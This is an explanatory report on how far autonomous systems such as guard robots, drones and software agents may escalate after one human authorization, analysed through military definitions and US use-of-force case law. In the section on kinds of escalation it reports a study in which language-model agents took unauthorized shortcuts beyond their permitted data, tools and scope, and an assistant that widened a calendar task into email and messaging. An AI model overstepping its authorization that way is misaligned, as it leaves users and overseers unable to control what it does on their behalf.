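# How Far an Autonomous System May Escalate After One Human Authorization

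## What a person hands over and what counts as escalation

An autonomous system is a machine or program that picks some of its own actions. People often start one with a single approval. For example, a commander launches a drone, a security guard sends out a robot, or an office worker asks a software agent to find a time for a meeting. The situation can change before the task ends, and the system may then be able to do something more serious than the person had in mind. How far it may go before a person must decide again is partly a legal question and partly an engineering one.

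In an invented case, a robot guards a warehouse yard at night. A human guard in a control room watches a man climb the fence, sees that his hands are empty, and presses a button that authorizes the robot to stop the intruder. The robot can speak, follow, block a doorway and give an electric shock. It rolls up to the man and orders him to stand still, but he runs. Near the loading dock he picks up a metal bar, and a second person comes round the corner and stands next to him. The guard has given the robot no further authorization since pressing the button.

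The guard's approval surely covered blocking the man's way inside the yard, since that is what stopping an intruder ordinarily means. Whether it covered chasing him out through the gate is doubtful, because he is leaving and will soon no longer be an intruder. A shock is even more doubtful. If the guard approved one at all, it was against an unarmed man. The bar makes him more dangerous, but it also creates a situation the guard never assessed. The guard decided nothing about the second person, who could be an accomplice or a night-shift worker checking on the noise. Yet "stop the intruder" could be read to cover every one of these steps.

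Most real guard robots could not get into this position. In 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, Proof News counted at least 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The machines mostly patrol, record and report. In Atlanta in May 2026, one robot dog followed two people suspected of breaking into cars while another alerted the police, according to a local news report relayed by Robotics and Automation News (2026). The company that runs the robots says it will never arm them.

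Robots that can use force do exist elsewhere, though. Schneier on Security's *Robot Police Officers* (2026) shared a video of a drone using a strong magnet to pull a knife out of a suspect's hand in Sacramento County in June 2026. An officer in goggles flew the drone. Security Today's *China Unveils First Robot Security Guard* (2016), citing Chinese state media, described a patrol robot that could shock people. Some robots therefore already follow people by themselves, while others use force under a pilot's control, and the warehouse case only requires combining the two.

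### The basic terms

Authorization is a person's recorded decision to let a system act within stated limits. Pressing the button recorded the guard's decision but set almost no limits. Handover is the moment after which the system chooses its next action without further human input. In the warehouse, authorization and handover happen at the same moment. They can also happen hours apart. If a commander authorizes a strike in the morning and an operator releases the drone in the afternoon, the facts behind the authorization may be out of date before the system acts.

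Escalation is a move to an action that is more harmful than the last, harder to reverse, or aimed at more or different people or things. Escalation authority is the set of escalations a system may make without a new human decision. That set can be empty even for a system with considerable autonomy. For example, a robot may be allowed to choose its own route, speed and warnings but have no authority to escalate.

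RAND's 2008 study of war, *Dangerous Thresholds*, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because one participant's view is enough, a combatant can escalate inadvertently by doing something it regards as routine but its enemy regards as a serious step up. Similarly, a robot that blocks the only exit is taking a mild step by its own settings, but the man may see an attack and reach for the bar. The definition above covers actions, not perceptions, because a machine's limit has to rest on something the machine can check. Whoever writes the limits should still expect mild steps to provoke people.

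The same study repeats a near-axiom of the field, that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons." This is harder to maintain after handover, because no person chooses the step from blocking to shocking. One can defend the saying by arguing that whoever pressed the button escalated in advance. That seems right for steps the person foresaw and approved, to the extent that the conditions were also clear. This defense fails for the second person at the loading dock, because nobody made any decision about that person.

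Engineers of software agents use "escalate" in nearly the opposite sense. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalating means passing a decision up to a human or other higher authority and suspending the agent until an answer comes back. This is closer to what lawyers and soldiers would call asking for orders. This report uses the term "re-confirmation" for a new human decision required before the system continues or escalates.

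### Four kinds of escalation

A system can go further than its last action in four ways, and the warehouse has room for all of them.

1. More severe force: the robot stops blocking the man's way and shocks him. Writers on strategy, HCSS in the Netherlands among them, call a rise in intensity vertical escalation.
2. Longer force: the robot gives a five-second shock and then keeps the current on, or gives another.
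3. New targets: the robot turns to the second person.
4. A wider area or purpose: the robot follows the man into the street, or stops guarding the warehouse and starts holding him for the police.

Limiting one form of escalation does not limit the others. A robot without a shock device can still follow someone for an hour, across two kilometres.

Using force for longer is the easiest form of escalation to overlook. It counts as escalation because the harm adds up, but the system issues no new command, so a safeguard that runs only before a new action never runs. A change of purpose is also hard to notice, because each step can look permissible. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives an office example. An assistant program has standing access to a user's calendar, email and messages, and the user asks it only to find free meeting slots in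 the calendar. It does so, then searches the email for context, and from there it can go on to draft and send messages. The platform's permissions allow each call, even though the user authorized only the calendar lookup.

Software agents do this without anyone pushing them. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, sort overstepping into data, tools, scope and time. These categories loosely match the four kinds above, since a forbidden tool is often a more powerful means and data outside the boundary often belongs to somebody new. They tested 13 language models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. The models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. The test was designed to tempt the models, which are no longer the strongest, so these rates don't show how often agents overstep in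 daily use. On 86 percent of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping, so the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary.

### In the loop, on the loop and full autonomy

The usual way to describe human control is by the person's role in the decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, also called full autonomy, the system needs neither approval nor a supervisor.

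The US military has its own categories. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, sets out three:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

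The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop," operator-supervised weapons to "on the loop," and autonomous weapons to "full autonomy." The match is rough, and it is roughest for semi-autonomous weapons, which matters for escalation. Once an operator selects a specific target group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, the weapon may track the tanks, rank them and time its own shots. A weapon that people describe as "in the loop" may therefore use force several times on one approval.

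Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case where this goes wrong. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The question is whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. Under the directive, a model of tank is too general to count as a specific target group, so the drones may not attack every tank of that model. As in the warehouse example, the situation changed after the person approved it, and the definitions leave open whether the scattered tanks are still the group the commander approved.

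The level of autonomy is also partly a matter of choice. The same article describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself but which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, so the procedure allows less autonomy than the hardware would. In the warehouse, the level changes within a minute. The guard is in the loop for the first order and on the loop while watching the screen, and once the guard turns to another camera, the robot is, for practical purposes, fully autonomous. None of these labels specifies how severe the force may become or how long it may last, so escalation authority needs to be stated separately.

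The Department of Defense wrote the directive for its own use. It covers lethal and non-lethal force but excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it applies to neither a private guard robot nor an email assistant. The text may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until early September, to issue an update. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should cover the software that assigns targets to weapons as well as the weapons themselves, and it would be odd to leave that software out if it chooses the targets.

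### Two bodies of law

Most legal limits on force come from policing law and the law of armed conflict, and the same act can be lawful under one and unlawful under the other. Policing law covers the state's use of force against people under its authority. In the United States it rests mainly on the Constitution, which requires force to be objectively reasonable, and in many other countries it rests mainly on human rights law. The law of armed conflict covers how parties to a war fight each other.

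Police and soldiers may use force in different circumstances because the law treats the people they face differently. A police officer faces someone with a right to life and, if accused of a crime, a right to a trial. Police may use force to protect people or to make an arrest, depending on what the person is doing. A soldier in a war may attack enemy fighters because of who they are, even if they are asleep or retreating, as long as they have not surrendered or been put out of action by wounds. The law of armed conflict also tolerates some expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated, while police have no general allowance of that kind.

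A person who runs away usually becomes less of a threat, so policing law permits less force against them. Under the law of war, an enemy soldier who runs to a new position remains a lawful target. A machine that treats "target is fleeing" the same way in both settings will be wrong in one of them. Uniforms don't reliably show which law applies, since soldiers who run a checkpoint or control a crowd are often doing police work. Neither body of law normally applies directly to a private company's guard robot. Ordinary criminal law and tort law govern it, with policing law as the nearest developed model.

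When police use of force violates a person's federal rights in the United States, that person can sue under Section 1983, a federal statute that covers people acting with state or local government authority. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages in such suits unless they broke clearly established law.

### The design problem

The two simplest designs, both bad, are to grant access for a whole session and never revisit it, or to ask for confirmation after every action. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes both for software agents.

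Asking every time takes time and people. If the guard needs eight seconds to look at the picture and answer, a man running at five metres a second covers 40 metres in that time, and three changes in the situation mean 24 seconds of waiting. The load is heavier in war. CSIS says a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people for one drone hitting one target, and argues that human operators will not be able to keep up with the data and tempo of larger fleets. CSIS favours more autonomy, but the staffing problem it describes is real.

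The acceptable delay depends on what could happen during it. If a salvo of missiles is incoming, waiting may lead to the loss of the ship. If the man in the yard is only running, waiting means losing the chance to catch him, which a guard can accept. If he swings the bar at a night-shift worker, eight seconds is far too long.

Asking once has the opposite fault. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how people and agents fail together, describes grants of authority that stay in use after their original conditions have changed, though no one has renewed or narrowed them. The user gives no further permission, but the old one is treated as covering more. In the warehouse, the robot shocks a second person based on a decision about the first, and anyone who later asks who decided on that shock will find a button press from before the second person arrived.

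Agent builders already use something in between. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common arrangements: approval before each consequential action, review afterwards, and triggers that make the agent halt and ask when it meets a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation. Review afterwards does little to help a person who has already received a shock. Triggers look more promising, but somebody has to choose them before handover. For the robot in the yard, that means deciding whether the running, the bar or the second person is enough to make it stop and ask.

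## Finding the limits in police use-of-force law

American courts have spent decades deciding which changes in a situation let a police officer use more force and which take that permission away. In their cases, as in the warehouse yard, a suspect runs, picks something up, or stops being dangerous. We will assume from here on that a police department owns the robot, so that the rulings apply to it directly.

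The rulings rest on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Arresting or shooting a person is a seizure. Courts ask whether the force was objectively reasonable, judging it from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight.

### The three factors and the deadly-force rule

The test comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). In November 1984 Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a store for orange juice. He saw a long line, hurried out and got back in the car. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and stopped the car half a mile away. Graham got out, ran around the car twice and briefly passed out on the curb. Other officers arrived, handcuffed him, ignored his friend's pleas to get him sugar, pushed his face into the hood of the car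 and threw him headfirst into a police cruiser. They released him once Connor learned that nothing had happened at the store. According to the opinion on FindLaw, he suffered a broken foot, cut wrists, a bruised forehead and an injured shoulder.

The lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted in good faith or out of malice. The Supreme Court dropped that question, because an officer's motives have no bearing on whether the force was reasonable. It sent the case back without deciding whether these officers had gone too far. The opinion names three things to weigh:

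1. how severe the suspected crime is;
2. whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to the officers or others;
3. whether the suspect is actively resisting arrest or trying to flee.

FLETC's *Part II*, a federal police training page, compares the factors to a checklist of possible justifications. It adds that the list is incomplete and that not every factor applies in every case.

A test that ignores motive suits a machine, which has none. It is harder to apply the part of the test that considers what the officer knew at the time, because in the yard the information is split between the guard and the robot. The guard saw a man with empty hands, and only the robot's camera recorded the bar. It isn't clear whether a court would combine what the guard saw with what the camera recorded.

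The factors also change independently. Trespassing remains a minor crime throughout. When the man runs, the third factor counts more heavily against him, while the second usually counts less. When he picks up the bar, the second factor counts more, but how much more depends on whether anyone is within reach. A robot that combined the factors into one score could treat a man who runs away the same as a man who raises a weapon.

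Severity of the crime is the easiest factor to get wrong in software, because a crime's legal label is easy to look up. Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, found that some courts measure severity by the possible jail term, some by whether the crime is a felony, and others by whether it is violent. Wanebo prefers to ask whether the crime gave officers reason to think the suspect was dangerous. His example is Bernard Madoff, who faced eleven felony charges and was sentenced to 150 years for fraud. None of this could have justified violence in arresting him. A felony label is therefore a poor guide to how much force a robot should use.

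Deadly force has a stricter rule, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). One night in 1974, two Memphis officers answered a call about a break-in. Officer Elton Hymon went behind the house and saw Edward Garner run across the yard and stop at a six-foot fence. By flashlight, Hymon could see Garner's face and hands, and was "reasonably sure" that he was unarmed. Hymon called out "police, halt." Garner started to climb, and Hymon, convinced that he would get away, shot him in the back of the head. Garner, who was fifteen, had taken ten dollars and a purse.

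Tennessee law allowed officers to use "all the necessary means" to arrest someone who fled. The Court held that this went too far. Police may use deadly force only if it is necessary to prevent an escape and they have probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm to them or others. They must also give a warning where feasible. A suspect can count as such a threat if he threatens an officer with a weapon, or if there is probable cause to believe that he has committed a crime involving serious physical harm.

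For a machine, this means that a suspect's flight can never by itself justify deadly force. The warning condition is also stricter for a robot, because a robot with a loudspeaker can usually talk and act at once, while an officer who comes face to face with a gun may have no time to speak. A shock device does not normally count as deadly force, so the robot in the yard would mostly face the three-factor test, but using the device would still require a reason other than the man's speed.

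Tennessee's side objected that the rule would force officers to make impossible split-second judgments. The Court replied that states that already limited deadly force to dangerous suspects had not found their standard hard to apply. Most police departments had gone further on their own, so written limits on escalation were already common in policing. In one survey, 86.8 percent of departmental and municipal policies explicitly barred officers from shooting at just any felon.

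### The whole encounter counts

In April 2016, Officer Roberto Felix pulled over Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston because the car Barnes was driving had unpaid tolls. The U.S. Supreme Court described the stop in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Barnes had no license with him and rummaged through some papers. Felix said he smelled marijuana. Barnes opened the trunk from his seat and switched off the engine. All of this took less than two minutes. Felix then told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn. Felix's head was above the roof, so he could not see inside. He shouted at Barnes not to move and fired twice, the first time two seconds after stepping onto the sill. Barnes was fatally hit but managed to stop the car about five seconds after it began to move.

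The lower courts looked only at the two seconds. Under the moment-of-threat rule, they asked whether the officer was in danger when he fired, and an officer clinging to a moving car plainly is. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, four federal appeals courts have followed that rule, including the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the moment-of-threat rule. Courts must look at the "totality of the circumstances," and that inquiry "has no time limit." The Court said the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand it. They can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent.

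The Court's own example was *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which the earlier events helped the police. Donald Rickard drove away from a traffic stop and led six police cars on a chase that lasted more than five minutes and passed 100 miles an hour. His car spun into a parking lot and nearly stopped against a cruiser, but its wheels were spinning, and he put it into reverse. An officer fired three shots, Rickard got away onto another street, and other officers fired 12 more. He and his passenger died. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the Court held that a reasonable officer could only have concluded that Rickard meant to resume a flight that had already endangered dozens of people. A court that looked only at the moment when his car had nearly stopped would have missed that earlier danger.

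The same opinion limits how far earlier danger can justify force, because the history also includes whether the threat has ended. The Court wrote that it would be "a different case" if the officers had started a second round of shots after the first had clearly incapacitated Rickard, or if he had clearly given himself up.

A robot that decides from the last few seconds of video has the moment-of-threat rule built into it, although *Barnes* instructs judges and does not concern machines. Suppose the yard robot uses a ten-second window. At second 5 the man shouts that he works the night shift and has lost his badge. At second 40 he picks up the bar. By then the shout has dropped out of the window, leaving only an intruder with a weapon. A reasonable officer would remember the shout and might at least ask for a name. The same robot would probably underestimate the danger if the man had swung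 a bottle at a passer-by at second 5 and stood still with one hand inside his jacket at second 40.

So the system has to carry the history of the encounter and use it when choosing what to do. That history includes:

- the reason for the stop and what the human knew when authorizing it;
- the warnings the robot gave and how the person answered;
- any threats, with the time each began and ended;
- the robot's own moves, such as blocking an exit.

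A log that only investigators read would help a court but not the man in the yard. Machines also have to share the history of an encounter with each other. Five of the six cruisers joined the *Plumhoff* chase after it began, and a robot that arrives halfway through an encounter needs a record of what happened before it arrived.

In *Plumhoff*, the driver's daughter argued that the passenger's presence made 15 shots excessive. The Court refused to consider that in her claim, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and left open whether the passenger could have had a separate claim. For a robot, the safer reading is that nothing the first man at the loading dock did counts against the person who walks up beside him, so the robot needs a separate history for each of them.

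It is less clear how much difference the wider view makes in practice. The *Barnes* case went back to the Fifth Circuit, which ruled for the officer again in September 2025. According to 600 Camp's legal blog post *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025), the court this time considered the stop, the ignored commands and the attempt to drive off on a busy freeway. In 2024, Judge Patrick Higginbotham had written separately to criticize the moment-of-threat rule and had said that he would find the shooting unreasonable on a wider view. But Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test* (2025) reports that he wrote the new ruling, which took the wider view and found the shooting reasonable.

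The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, called the result appalling and argued that a jury should have decided the question. It fears a rule that lets officers shoot anyone who flees a traffic stop, however trivial the offense. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Barnes*, which three other justices joined, gives some support to such a rule. Kavanaugh stressed that a driver who pulls away may be hiding something worse than unpaid tolls, and that an officer then has no safe options. But he also wrote that courts must still decide whether the force was reasonable.

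Three months later the same appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (2025), reached the opposite result in a different case. It revived a suit by the mother of Estevan Ramirez, who was running from police when an officer in Lake Worth, Texas, shot him in 2021. 600 Camp's *Clearly Established, Sort Of* (2026) gives the facts the majority relied on. The officer missed with his first shot, then fired six more rounds without warning. Four hit Ramirez in the back of the head and shoulders, and the officer then asked, "did he have a gun?" A jury could infer from this that Ramirez posed no immediate threat. One judge dissented, interpreting the videos and radio traffic quite differently. In May 2026 the officer asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

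If one judge can reach opposite answers on the same shooting, a designer should not expect to calculate the right answer from a complete record. The record can still prevent errors the robot would make by forgetting. Whoever writes the permission table has to decide whether fixed rules can replace a case-by-case test at all.

### Danger that the police created

Officer Felix was in danger largely because he had jumped onto a moving car. *Barnes* leaves open whether that counts against him. The lower courts had considered only the last two seconds before the shooting, so they never addressed the question, and the Supreme Court declined to decide it before they did. The Court had also left the question undecided in 2017.

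Felix's lawyers argued that an officer doesn't lose the right of self-defense by making a mistake. This argument is serious because officers have to step into dangerous places, and a rule that took away that right after every mistake would be unworkable. But if courts ignore how the danger arose, an officer can create the need to shoot and then use it to justify shooting.

The trial court in *Plumhoff* reasoned that the police could not rely on the danger of a chase that they had chosen to continue. The Supreme Court rejected this because it would reward suspects for driving recklessly. So pursuing someone does not, by itself, make the police responsible for how dangerously that person flees. Jumping onto the car is a different kind of act, and the law on it is still unsettled. Police1's review of 2025 listed "officer-created jeopardy" among the questions still to come.

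With a robot, the question of whether police created the danger begins at deployment. Suppose the department sends the robot into the yard, it blocks the only exit, and the man grabs the bar because he is cornered. If courts consider danger that the police created, the choice to send this robot and the route it took can be used to argue against the shock. If courts treat the bar simply as a new threat, a robot that frightens people would keep creating grounds for using its shock device. I would not want a machine to work that way even if every court allowed it.

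Unlike Felix, a robot can't be hurt. The second *Graham* factor concerns threats to officers or others, and a man who swings a bar at an unattended robot threatens only property. An officer in Felix's position relies mainly on self-defense to justify force, but that argument doesn't apply to the robot until a person comes within the man's reach. The robot can therefore back off in cases where an officer might have had to shoot.

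The hard case is when the cornered man turns on a night-shift worker. The worker needs protection even if the robot caused the danger. Here, how the confrontation began matters mostly afterwards, when someone has to answer for the decision to send the robot. A cautious design would let the robot protect the worker but would never treat a danger only to itself as grounds for escalation. The record should also begin before handover so that it includes the deployment decision.

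### Force from a distance

On 7 July 2016, near the end of a protest march in Dallas, Micah Johnson opened fire on the police with a rifle, killing five officers. Within about fifteen minutes the police had trapped him in a back hallway of a community college, behind a brick corner where no officer could get a clear shot. To reach him, they would have had to cross roughly thirty feet of open corridor. More than four hours of negotiation and gunfire followed.

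Wanebo reconstructs the decision. At about 12:30 a.m. the police chief, David Brown, asked for creative plans to end the standoff. When he returned fifteen minutes later, there was a plan to put explosives on a remotely controlled bomb-disposal vehicle and drive it around the corner. Brown approved it on the way to the hospital to meet the families of the dead officers. Negotiations then broke down and another gunfight began. Bomb squad officers loaded a pound of C-4 onto the vehicle's arm and drove it down the hallway, while Johnson shot at it without effect. Just before 1:30 a.m. they detonated the charge and killed him, the first time an American police force had killed someone by remote control.

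The robot had no authority to escalate. An officer steered it and people decided when to set off the bomb, so they could have stopped at any point if Johnson had surrendered. The bomb went off well under an hour after Brown's approval. The situation changed in that time, but the new gunfight only strengthened the case for force.

Under *Graham*, courts must allow for the "split-second judgments" that officers often have to make in tense and uncertain circumstances. Wanebo argues that this allowance should not apply when police have hours to think and can act from safety. It makes sense for an officer who suddenly faces a knife and reacts out of fear, training and muscle memory. But a court that looks only at the moment of the trigger pull will treat that officer the same as a police sniper who shoots hours into an unchanging standoff.

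Wanebo therefore proposes what the article calls the Dallas test, an addition to *Graham* for any case in which the officer had time to think. It asks:

- how much time the officers had before deciding on lethal force;
- whether workable nonlethal options existed, and whether the officers considered them;
- whether the situation was static or kept changing;
- whether the suspect posed an imminent threat or was only in a position to pose one.

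Nonlethal options can work surprisingly well when there is time to use them. In the seventh hour of one standoff, police distracted an armed man with loudspeakers and a helicopter while a remotely controlled vehicle approached from behind and took his rifle with its claw. He surrendered soon afterwards. The Sacramento County drone with the magnet is a similar nonlethal option.

Wanebo's last factor is the most useful for writing a machine's limits. A man holding a bar ten metres from anyone could become a threat, and he is one once he raises the bar over someone. An officer with half a second to decide may confuse the two situations, and courts forgive that, but the mistake is harder to excuse when there is more time.

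The opposing view is that a remote robot is legally just another weapon. *Graham* applies to all force used by police, deadly or not, whatever the weapon. Courts have also repeatedly said that officers need not choose the least intrusive means, because a judge with time to reflect can almost always imagine a gentler one. And if courts judged officers more harshly for using force from a safe position, officers would have a reason to put themselves in danger.

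Much of this is right, and Wanebo accepts some of it. The article treats the vehicle as an extension of the officer who controls it, and even under the stricter test it finds the killing of Johnson reckless but reasonable, and so constitutional. The main dispute is about time, and I think Wanebo has the better argument. Courts make allowance for split-second judgments because some encounters require them, and they should not extend it to encounters that don't. *Barnes* has since strengthened this argument, because a court can no longer ignore the four hours before the bomb. But it did not adopt Wanebo's closer scrutiny of nonlethal alternatives, and the older cases on that question still stand.

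Wanebo deliberately excludes machines that decide for themselves, which complicate the question of time. A robot may choose to shock someone within milliseconds, but the people who wrote its rules had months. Neither the robot nor its designers act under the adrenaline and fear that excuse an officer. A department that claimed the split-second allowance for its robot would be trying to excuse a decision somebody made at a desk. I would still keep part of the allowance, because bad light and sudden movement can mislead a camera as well as an eye, and a designer cannot foresee every scene. Honest mistakes about the facts deserve some latitude, but the designers had time to decide how the robot should respond to a given set of facts.

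San Francisco tried to settle in advance who could make such a decision. California law requires elected officials to approve how police use military equipment, and on 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let police use robots to kill. The policy required an imminent risk to life, and officers had to have tried other force or de-escalation, or concluded that neither would work. Only the chief, an assistant chief or the deputy chief of special operations could authorize it. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might fit them with explosives, as Dallas had. After a week of protest, the board reversed itself, temporarily barred the lethal use and sent the question back to committee.

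Other rules focus on the hardware. In 2015 North Dakota became the first state to let police arm drones with less-lethal weapons such as Tasers, and a 2018 federal law generally forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorizes it. San Francisco's short-lived policy came closer to addressing escalation, because it tied the most severe step to a named rank and to conditions that someone had to check first. Brown's order in Dallas would probably have satisfied it. But a senior officer's approval doesn't settle how long the approval remains valid. If Johnson had thrown out his rifle while the robot was rolling toward him, the officer at the controls could have stopped it, whereas an autonomous robot would have needed an instruction to stop, written before it set off.

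## How courts judge force that runs on after one release

After an officer releases a police dog with a command, the dog chooses its own next action. It finds a person, bites, and usually keeps biting until its handler makes it stop. American courts have ruled on many such releases, which are close to a handover of control. They have also ruled on roadblocks and on guns rigged to doors, which can injure someone without any person acting at that moment.

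### Force that a person sets in motion

On the night of 23 October 1984, a man named Brower fled the police in a stolen car at high speed for about 20 miles and died when he hit their roadblock. His heirs said that officers had put an unlit 18-wheel truck across both lanes of the highway, behind a curve, and had pointed a police car's headlights at the road to blind him. A federal appeals court found no seizure, because Brower had had several chances to stop before he reached the truck.

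The Supreme Court reversed in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989). Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that police seize a person when they stop him by "the very instrumentality set in motion or put in place" for that purpose. Brower's choice to keep driving did not excuse the police, just as Edward Garner's choice to run had not excused the officer who shot him. Police can therefore seize someone with an object that stops him after they have let go of it.

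The opinion excludes accidents. If an empty police car slips its brake and pins a passerby against a wall, the passerby probably has a tort claim but not a Fourth Amendment claim. The same is true if the passerby is a wanted murderer running from two officers. Although the police wanted him stopped and their car stopped him, nobody used the car for that purpose.

Scalia wanted courts to find a seizure even when the force goes further than the officer meant, as when a bullet in the heart "was meant only for the leg," or a gun goes off when the officer meant only to club the man with it. In the warehouse yard, a robot that rolls down a ramp because its brakes fail resembles the parked car. If the guard sends the robot to block the man and it shocks him instead, the case looks more like the bullet, and the guard's milder intention probably wouldn't take the shock outside the Fourth Amendment.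 A software fault during a deliberate stop is harder to place, but it seems closer to the bullet because somebody sent the machine to stop that man.

A seizure is unlawful only if it is unreasonable, which depends partly on how the device was set up. Brower's heirs could seek damages for his death because they claimed that the police had placed the roadblock behind a blind curve, in a way likely to kill him. The police would not have been liable for the death if the heirs had complained only that there was no good reason to stop him, and he had hit a roadblock he could have stopped for. For a robot, the equivalent of the blind curve would be its settings, such as how close it comes before it speaks or how much current it uses.

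The law is less clear when the device hurts the wrong person. Under *Brower*, a seizure can occur even when police take hold of someone they did not mean to. But in *Hight v. Williams*, Judge Stras (2026) found no seizure where a deputy fired at a dog and missed, and a bullet fragment hit its owner in the leg. Everything the deputy did and said showed an intent to stop the dog, not the woman. The chief judge agreed with the result but objected to the test, because an earlier ruling had left room to consider what the officer privately intended.

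That earlier ruling, *Irish v. McNamara*, by Judge Kobes (2024), involved an unleashed police dog that cleared a cemetery fence in pursuit of a suspect. About 35 seconds later, it attacked Daniel Irish, an officer who had joined the chase and said he never heard that a dog was loose. Irish argued that a handler who releases a dog to bite the first person it finds intends that bite, even if the dog finds the wrong person. The court did not decide whether he was right, but gave the handler immunity because the law was unsettled. It also distinguished mistakes about identity, which courts tend to treat as seizures, from accidental harm to bystanders, which they tend not to.

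By that distinction, police would probably seize the night-shift worker if their robot misidentified the worker as the intruder, but not if a probe aimed at the intruder missed and hit the worker. The worker gets the same shock in both cases, so a designer has to prevent both, however a court would classify them.

### The spring gun

Ordinary tort law covers a company's guard robot, and the nearest rule comes from the Iowa Supreme Court's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into for years. In 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it toward the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. Marvin Katko came in looking for old bottles and jars, opened the bedroom door, and lost much of his lower right leg.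 A jury awarded him $30,000, and the court upheld the award.

An owner may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. Briney could not lawfully have shot a man for stealing jars if he had been in the bedroom himself, so he could not lawfully set a gun to shoot him. Aiming the gun low did not make the trap lawful, because a shotgun blast to the legs is still likely to cause serious injury.

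This rule permits some devices. If the person at the door had been a killer whom Briney could lawfully have shot, the spring gun's shot might have been lawful too, but only by luck, because the gun would also have fired at a child or a firefighter. A robot can tell some of these people apart, and its maker could fairly argue that it should be allowed more latitude than a spring gun. That argument holds only for facts the robot can check. If it cannot tell an employee from an intruder in the dark, it should use only force that would be lawful against an employee.

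### Releasing the dog

Many police dogs work by a method called bite and hold, in which the handler chooses the building and when to release the dog, but the dog chooses whom to bite. In *Becker v. Elfreich* (2016), Judge Manion recounted testimony by Officer Zachary Elfreich of Evansville, Indiana, about his dog Axel. On the command "find him," Axel would bite the first person he found, even if that person was not the target or had surrendered, and would hold on until told to let go.

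In *Ellis v. Pierce County* (2025), an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit focused on a handler's decision to deploy his dog and his later failure to call it off, although he said he had ordered only a search. The handler, Deputy Levi Redding, was looking for Jenni Ellis, who had walked out of her house in slippers and pajamas after a domestic fight. His dog went around a hedge on a 30-foot lead and bit her where he could not see. Redding called the bite "spontaneous, uncommanded and unexpected," but he had also explained it by saying, "That's what he's trained to do," and trainers had taught the dog to bite whoever was at the end of a track.

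The Eighth Circuit treats a truly spontaneous dog bite as an accident, not a seizure. A robot's operator might try the same defense, but it should fail if the robot did what its makers built it to do. For example, an operator who ordered only a patrol would have a weak defense if the patrol mode includes shocks.

A dog's training also affects how serious a court considers the force to be. The *Becker* court could not say whether using Axel amounted to deadly force, because it did not know enough about how hard he had learned to bite or whether he behaved as trained. It quoted an earlier judge's view that a dog that finds a suspect and barks until the handler comes is plainly not a deadly weapon, but a German Shepherd conditioned to go for the throat surely is. The resulting injury does not determine whether the force was deadly. In an older case, a dog trained to seize suspects by the arm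 killed a man hiding under a car because it could reach only his neck, and the court still held that the force was not deadly. For a robot, the comparable evidence would be test records showing what it does when it cannot reach its usual target.

Police must warn a suspect before releasing a dog unless a warning is not feasible, for instance because it would expose an officer to danger. In April 2022 police in Des Moines, Iowa, surrounded a house to arrest Tyrone Cameron for a murder committed five days earlier. He jumped off the roof and started to run, and an officer released a dog without warning him. In *Cameron v. City of Des Moines*, Judge Gruender (2026) held that a jury could find this unreasonable. A warning often makes surrender more likely, and although the police had good reason to think Cameron dangerous, they hadn't explained why warning him would have made him more so.

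The city pointed out that another officer had told a resident that somebody would get bitten if she wasn't honest. The court did not count this as a warning in its ruling, because nothing showed that Cameron could hear it. Shouting during the about five seconds Bero took to reach him would not have helped either, because he complained of being given no chance to surrender before the release. A robot that announces itself while it is already charging at someone has the same problem. The warning has to reach the person and leave enough time to obey, and both depend on distance, noise and language.

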